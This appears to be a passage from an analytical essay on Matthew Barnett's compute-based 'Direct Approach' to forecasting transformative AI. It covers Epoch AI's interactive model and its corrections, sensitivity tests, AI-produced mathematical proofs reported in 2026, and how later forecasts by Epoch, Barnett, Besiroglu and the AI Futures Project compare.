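Here A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy worked less well, because the errors of the two steps compound. Barnett's method also predicts loss first, and it then needs a further step to infer competence from how hard the text is to tell from human writing.

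Krajewski and colleagues also review studies in which loss predicts average benchmark error well, and others in which an ability appears only once loss falls below a threshold. So loss contains information about ability, at least over modest extrapolations. But reaching the paper-length target takes a much larger extrapolation, to about 35 million times Chinchilla's training compute with the published constants. Benchmarks don't solve Barnett's original problem either, since no score marks when AI becomes transformative.

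Current training practice weakens the connection further. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for correct answers or working code whether or not the output resembles human writing. The Chinchilla law doesn't cover this stage, and no public scaling law for it is as widely accepted. Cao and colleagues found that tuning raises the loss on human text, so a model can become more useful while moving away from Barnett's target.

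### Proofs that nobody would mistake for human work

Mathematics now offers clear cases of text that shows competence without passing for human. *The Mathocalypse*, by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that some passages were unclear and that it referred to earlier work without explaining why. Although the proof is correct, an expert judge would hardly need a whole paper of such text to tell that a human didn't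 write it.

A model can also be easy to recognise by the length of its output. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, so this figure overstates the amount of reasoning. Still, the proof illustrates the earlier objection that a result stated in a line or two can need an argument far longer than a paper.

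In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often been extremely confident that it was 2. A model trained only to match what experts write would also have learned to favour 2, which would have lowered its loss on their papers. The day before the matrix multiplication result, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size.

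These results refute the idea that AI can only rehash what people already know. They don't confirm Barnett's particular reply, because the systems were not trained only to imitate human text, so their success doesn't show what a lower pretraining loss would achieve alone. They also show that imitation is a harder test than necessary in mathematics, where a proof checker can assess competence directly. One of the 2023 commenters had expected AI to progress faster in code and mathematics than in other fields, because a model can easily be trained there by acting and learning from the consequences. Drug trials and most laboratory science don't provide feedback so easily, so the objection about experiments still stands.

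Even a model that reasons as well as a scientist might not change the economy quickly. Barnett conceded that his assumption that good reasoning would lead to economic transformation was questionable. He hoped to address this by combining his method with Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which simulates how AI affects research and economic growth, but he had not yet done so. Epoch AI's interactive model keeps the assumption and dates the arrival of TAI to the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement.

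## From compute to arrival dates

To turn a compute requirement into a date, the method needs a forecast of how quickly developers' compute will grow. Barnett's central range for the requirement, based on 2022 algorithms, was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a hard upper bound. GPT-4, released a month after his post, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, so even the bottom of the central range was about 50,000 times as much.

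### Barnett's first dates

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* originally had no chart of arrival dates, because Barnett didn't want one to circulate without its context. Someone persuaded him to add a preliminary chart, which he warned readers not to take too seriously. One commenter read the median as about 2041, with a 75% chance of transformative AI by about 2060. When the commenter substituted his own range for the slowdown factor, 25 to 75, both dates moved by only a year. He had chosen that range after judging that ChatGPT could write a tweet and probably a short blog post, but not a research paper.

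Another reader noticed that the chart put about a 12% probability on TAI having already arrived, slightly more than on all the years from then until 2027. Barnett had estimated each input by asking what TAI ought to require, without checking whether the combination implied a date in the past. A slow judge and a short horizon together can imply that TAI requires less compute than developers have already used. Barnett replied that 12% wasn't that bad for a model deduced a priori. He added that Bio Anchors starts the same way, then cuts off some of the probability and rescales the rest. He hadn't yet done this because he didn't know the best method.

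That defence is reasonable for a first draft, but anyone using the chart as a forecast needs the rescaled version. Removing the 12% would move the median from 2041 to roughly 2045, based on interpolation between the two dates the commenter read off the chart.

A third reader entered Barnett's range of compute requirements into Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which gave arrival dates from 2029 for 10^30 FLOP to 2044 for 10^35. He then doubled the model's returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought better fitted the evidence on algorithmic progress, and the dates moved to 2027 and 2033. Faster software gains matter far more when the compute requirement is high, because they have more time to compound.

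Barnett's personal forecast differed from his notebook's. In May 2023, he centred his own estimate of the compute requirement on 10^32 FLOP and expected TAI within about 15 years if nothing delayed it. He put his overall median later, at about 2045, to account for regulation, other delays and the possibility that his model was wrong.

### The interactive model, step by step

Epoch AI's interactive model repeats the calculation many times. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain input and follows compute year by year.

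The method first draws a compute requirement from the scaling law, the required horizon and the slowdown factor. The scaling exponents α and β each have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is large for exponents. Doubling the length of text over which a model can pass for a human writer takes about 220 times as much compute if both are one standard deviation below their central values, and about 50 times as much if both are one standard deviation above.

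Spending starts at $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and grows by 146% to 246% a year, roughly tripling each year. The ceiling on spending is between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. These ranges are 80% intervals. As spending approaches the ceiling, its growth slows to that of the world economy, about 1.9% a year.

The model then calculates how much computation a dollar buys. It projects the speed of leading graphics processors (GPUs), allows for gains of up to 250-fold from tailoring chips to AI, and multiplies speed by a chip's working life. In the model, owners replace chips after three years if chips improve by 30% a year, and after twelve if progress stops. At $5,000 per chip, a dollar bought about 4×10^17 FLOP in 2023, so $61 million bought about 2.4×10^25.

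One commenter on Barnett's post thought his hardware assumptions were optimistic because memory density was barely improving and manufacturers were struggling with yields on their newest processes. Another replied that shrinking transistors is not the only way to get more computation per dollar.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's baseline rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, estimated from progress in computer vision. A multiplier from a staff poll allows for faster or slower progress in potentially transformative models, and the model caps the total gain. It multiplies this gain by the compute developers can buy to get effective compute. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has exceeded the requirement by then.

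For a rough calculation with middle values, suppose that each year spending triples, computation per dollar rises 30% and algorithms improve 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows almost tenfold a year. Starting from 2.4×10^25 FLOP in 2023, it reaches 10^32 FLOP in late 2029.

### Two corrections to the requirement

The middle values for the horizon and the slowdown factor give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP. Most of the difference between this and 10^32 comes from a correction that Epoch AI applies because the method gives an upper bound. The correction shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25, measured on a logarithmic scale, to five-sevenths of its original size. It reduces 10^35 from ten orders of magnitude above 10^25 to about seven, or roughly 10^32, and reduces 10^30 to about 4×10^28.

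The size of this correction is a judgement. At tenfold growth a year, it brings the date forward by about three years. It also narrows the distribution by the same ratio, which is harder to justify. Knowing that a figure is an upper bound is a reason to lower it, but nobody knows how far the true requirement lies below the bound, so the uncertainty should arguably grow.

The other correction addresses the problem readers found in Barnett's chart. Epoch AI treats the arrival of TAI as a random event whose yearly rate is proportional to the compute of the largest training runs raised to the power 0.3. When the largest runs match the compute requirement, the expected wait is one year. The model then accounts for eleven years without TAI: eight with runs of about 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25.

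With these settings, a requirement of 10^23 FLOP keeps only about 0.2% of its original weight before rescaling, because if that much compute were enough, TAI would almost certainly have appeared already. A requirement of 10^25 keeps about 22%, and one of 10^30 keeps about 95%. Reducing the weights gradually makes more sense than ruling out everything below 10^25, since developers might have enough compute for some time before they learn to use it.

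### A median that moved from 2033 to 2029

In May 2024 Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 from the interactive model, with a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI now gives a median of 2029, with 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

The reason for the change is unknown, and Epoch AI's change log, which ends in March 2024, doesn't explain it. The interactive tool may have kept an old assumption about spending growth after the main results changed, but nobody has confirmed this. Until October 2023 the model assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, the trend for the very largest training runs, and its technical appendix still uses that slower rate. In the rough calculation above, the slower rate moves the arrival date from late 2029 to 2032, which is most of the gap.

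The probabilities rise quickly at first and then flatten, because simulations that don't meet the requirement early reach the limits on spending and algorithms, after which effective compute grows slowly. Epoch AI warns that such models can exaggerate the chance of very late dates, since they extrapolate past spending and research progress, whereas Davidson's model represents the economic processes behind those trends.

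Epoch AI also describes the model as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict, and says the output is not its authors' all-things-considered view.

### How much the inputs matter

Convergence Analysis changed one input at a time. It varied the slowdown factor and the horizon in the interactive model, and the scaling law in Epoch's Python notebook.

| Version | Change | Median arrival |
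|---|---|---|
| Interactive model | None | 2033 |
| Interactive model | Slowdown factor of 5 to 100, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Interactive model | Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Interactive model | Required horizon ten times longer | 2057 |
| Notebook | Published scaling law | 2054 |
| Notebook | Refitted scaling law | 2044 |

The change to 2–5 lowers the slowdown factor, though Convergence Analysis describes it as an increase. A lower factor means a better judge, which raises the compute requirement and delays arrival. Making the judge worse or the horizon shorter had much less effect. The earliest median the testers could produce was 2025, because the model already accounts for the fact that TAI had not appeared.

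For the longer horizon, the text is ten times as long, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 3 million, or about 45,000 after the five-sevenths correction. At the growth rates of the 2020s, developers would make up that difference in five or six years. But the median moved by 24 years, presumably because the spending ceiling had by then slowed growth in many simulations.

In the notebook, the refitted law also raises the probability of TAI by 2030 from 10% to 19%, and by 2050 from 43% to 62%. Those ten years can't simply be subtracted from the interactive model's median, because the two versions appear to use different estimates for the horizon and the slowdown factor. Convergence Analysis still expected a shift in the same direction, and found that worrying because 2033 was already so early.

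### Two hundred years of world GDP

Liu's estimate of 200 years of global GDP corresponds to about 4×10^34 FLOP, which is within Barnett's central range. The estimate therefore need not conflict with a median arrival date of 2029 or 2033, even though the two sound incompatible.

Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train and multiplies this by two billion, the increase in compute that a paper requires under the published scaling law with a slowdown factor of 10. The result is $20 quadrillion, about 200 times the world's output in 2023. Liu adds that humanity would finish in 2133 if it spent half of its GDP on the project every year and the economy grew at 2%.

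The calculation leaves out falling compute prices and better algorithms. If effective compute grows almost tenfold a year, as in the rough calculation, it increases by a factor of two billion in a little over nine years, which gives 2032. However, spending would have to triple every year until a single run cost about $1.7 trillion, the top of Epoch AI's range for the spending ceiling. The estimate also depends heavily on the scaling law. With the refitted exponents, going from GPT-4's 150 words to a 4,000-word paper takes about 100 million times the compute, and the cost falls to about ten years of world GDP.

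Liu and Epoch AI agree fairly closely about the size of the task. Epoch AI arrives at an earlier date because it assumes that compute will keep getting cheaper and more effective.

### What happened to the trends

Algorithms have improved faster than Epoch AI's baseline of 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold a year, at the top of Epoch AI's 80% range. Over three years, the baseline gives a 16-fold gain and the newer estimate more than 200-fold.

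Training runs, however, seem to have grown more slowly. The middle values used above imply a largest run of about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains. Other developers may have trained larger models, so this doesn't show that the projection for the world's largest run was wrong.

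If both figures are right, the two errors nearly cancel. The projection implied about 2×10^28 FLOP of effective compute in 2026, and a run of 10^26 FLOP with three years of sixfold annual gains comes to nearly the same amount. The 10^32 figure is still about 5,000 times larger.

This agreement may make the method look more accurate than it is. Ho and colleagues infer algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, whereas the progress that matters for the Direct Approach is a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of the sixfold gain may come from reinforcement learning, which does not necessarily bring models closer to passing as human authors.

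### From loss to benchmarks and tasks

Epoch's later forecasting relies much less on loss. In March 2025 it announced GATE, which *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away* describes as a compute-centric model of AI automation. GATE keeps compute as the main driver, but it addresses the economic step that Barnett had assumed without defence. Ege Erdil, the first author of the GATE paper, discussed the model's implications for wages and labour markets on the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI*.

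Benchmarks supply the measure of ability that loss was meant to provide. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, led by Anson Ho of Epoch, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models that were never given the same tests.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is more concrete still. In it, a staff member tries AI on parts of his own work and predicts when it will succeed. One task is to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI agent tried this but failed at the footnotes. He gave a 10% chance that AI would manage the whole task, slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Forecasts like these are easy to check, but they give little indication of when the economy as a whole will change.

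### What Barnett and Besiroglu have said since

Erdil and Barnett compared their expectations on an Epoch podcast in March 2025. Barnett's median estimate was that economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was 10 to 15 years away. His median for 30% growth was about 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that even an affordable AI as good as people at everything would produce it. That implies 30% growth in 2045 or a little later, close to the overall median for TAI he gave in May 2023.

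Barnett also argued that most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary work rather than brilliant research, since researchers are a small part of the economy. This weakens the case for using the writing of scientific papers as the transformative task. A model could write papers that pass for a scientist's and still be unable to do most jobs. He noted that AI agents of the time got stuck in loops on simple web pages.

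Besiroglu gave his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, after leaving Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045. Besiroglu said to "shade" that date earlier by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041.

Barnett still starts from compute, but he counts abilities instead of extrapolating loss. He said that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade, and that a major new ability had appeared with about every three orders of magnitude. AI might need several more abilities to do remote work, such as staying coherent over long periods and acting independently. Yet he saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and chip factories took a considerable share of world output.

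These interviews predate the advances of 2026, and many forecasters have since moved their dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracked researchers who had published more than one forecast. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

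### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Some of the earliest current dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

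Like Epoch's model, the AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, in this case an "automated coder" that can take over a laboratory's programming. It infers the requirement from signs such as how much AI speeds up researchers and how much revenue AI earns, rather than from a judge's ability to recognise text written by a language model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also relies on the research group METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Two of the forecasters estimated that this length was doubling every four to four and a half months.

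A forecast of automated AI research in 2027 is compatible with TAI arriving in 2029 or later. Software that replaces AI researchers could arrive years before an economic change comparable to the industrial revolution, especially if regulation or the need to build robots and factories slows that change. The AI Futures Project's milestone also doesn't require AI to write like a person, so reaching it early would not confirm Barnett's estimate of the compute needed to imitate human writing.
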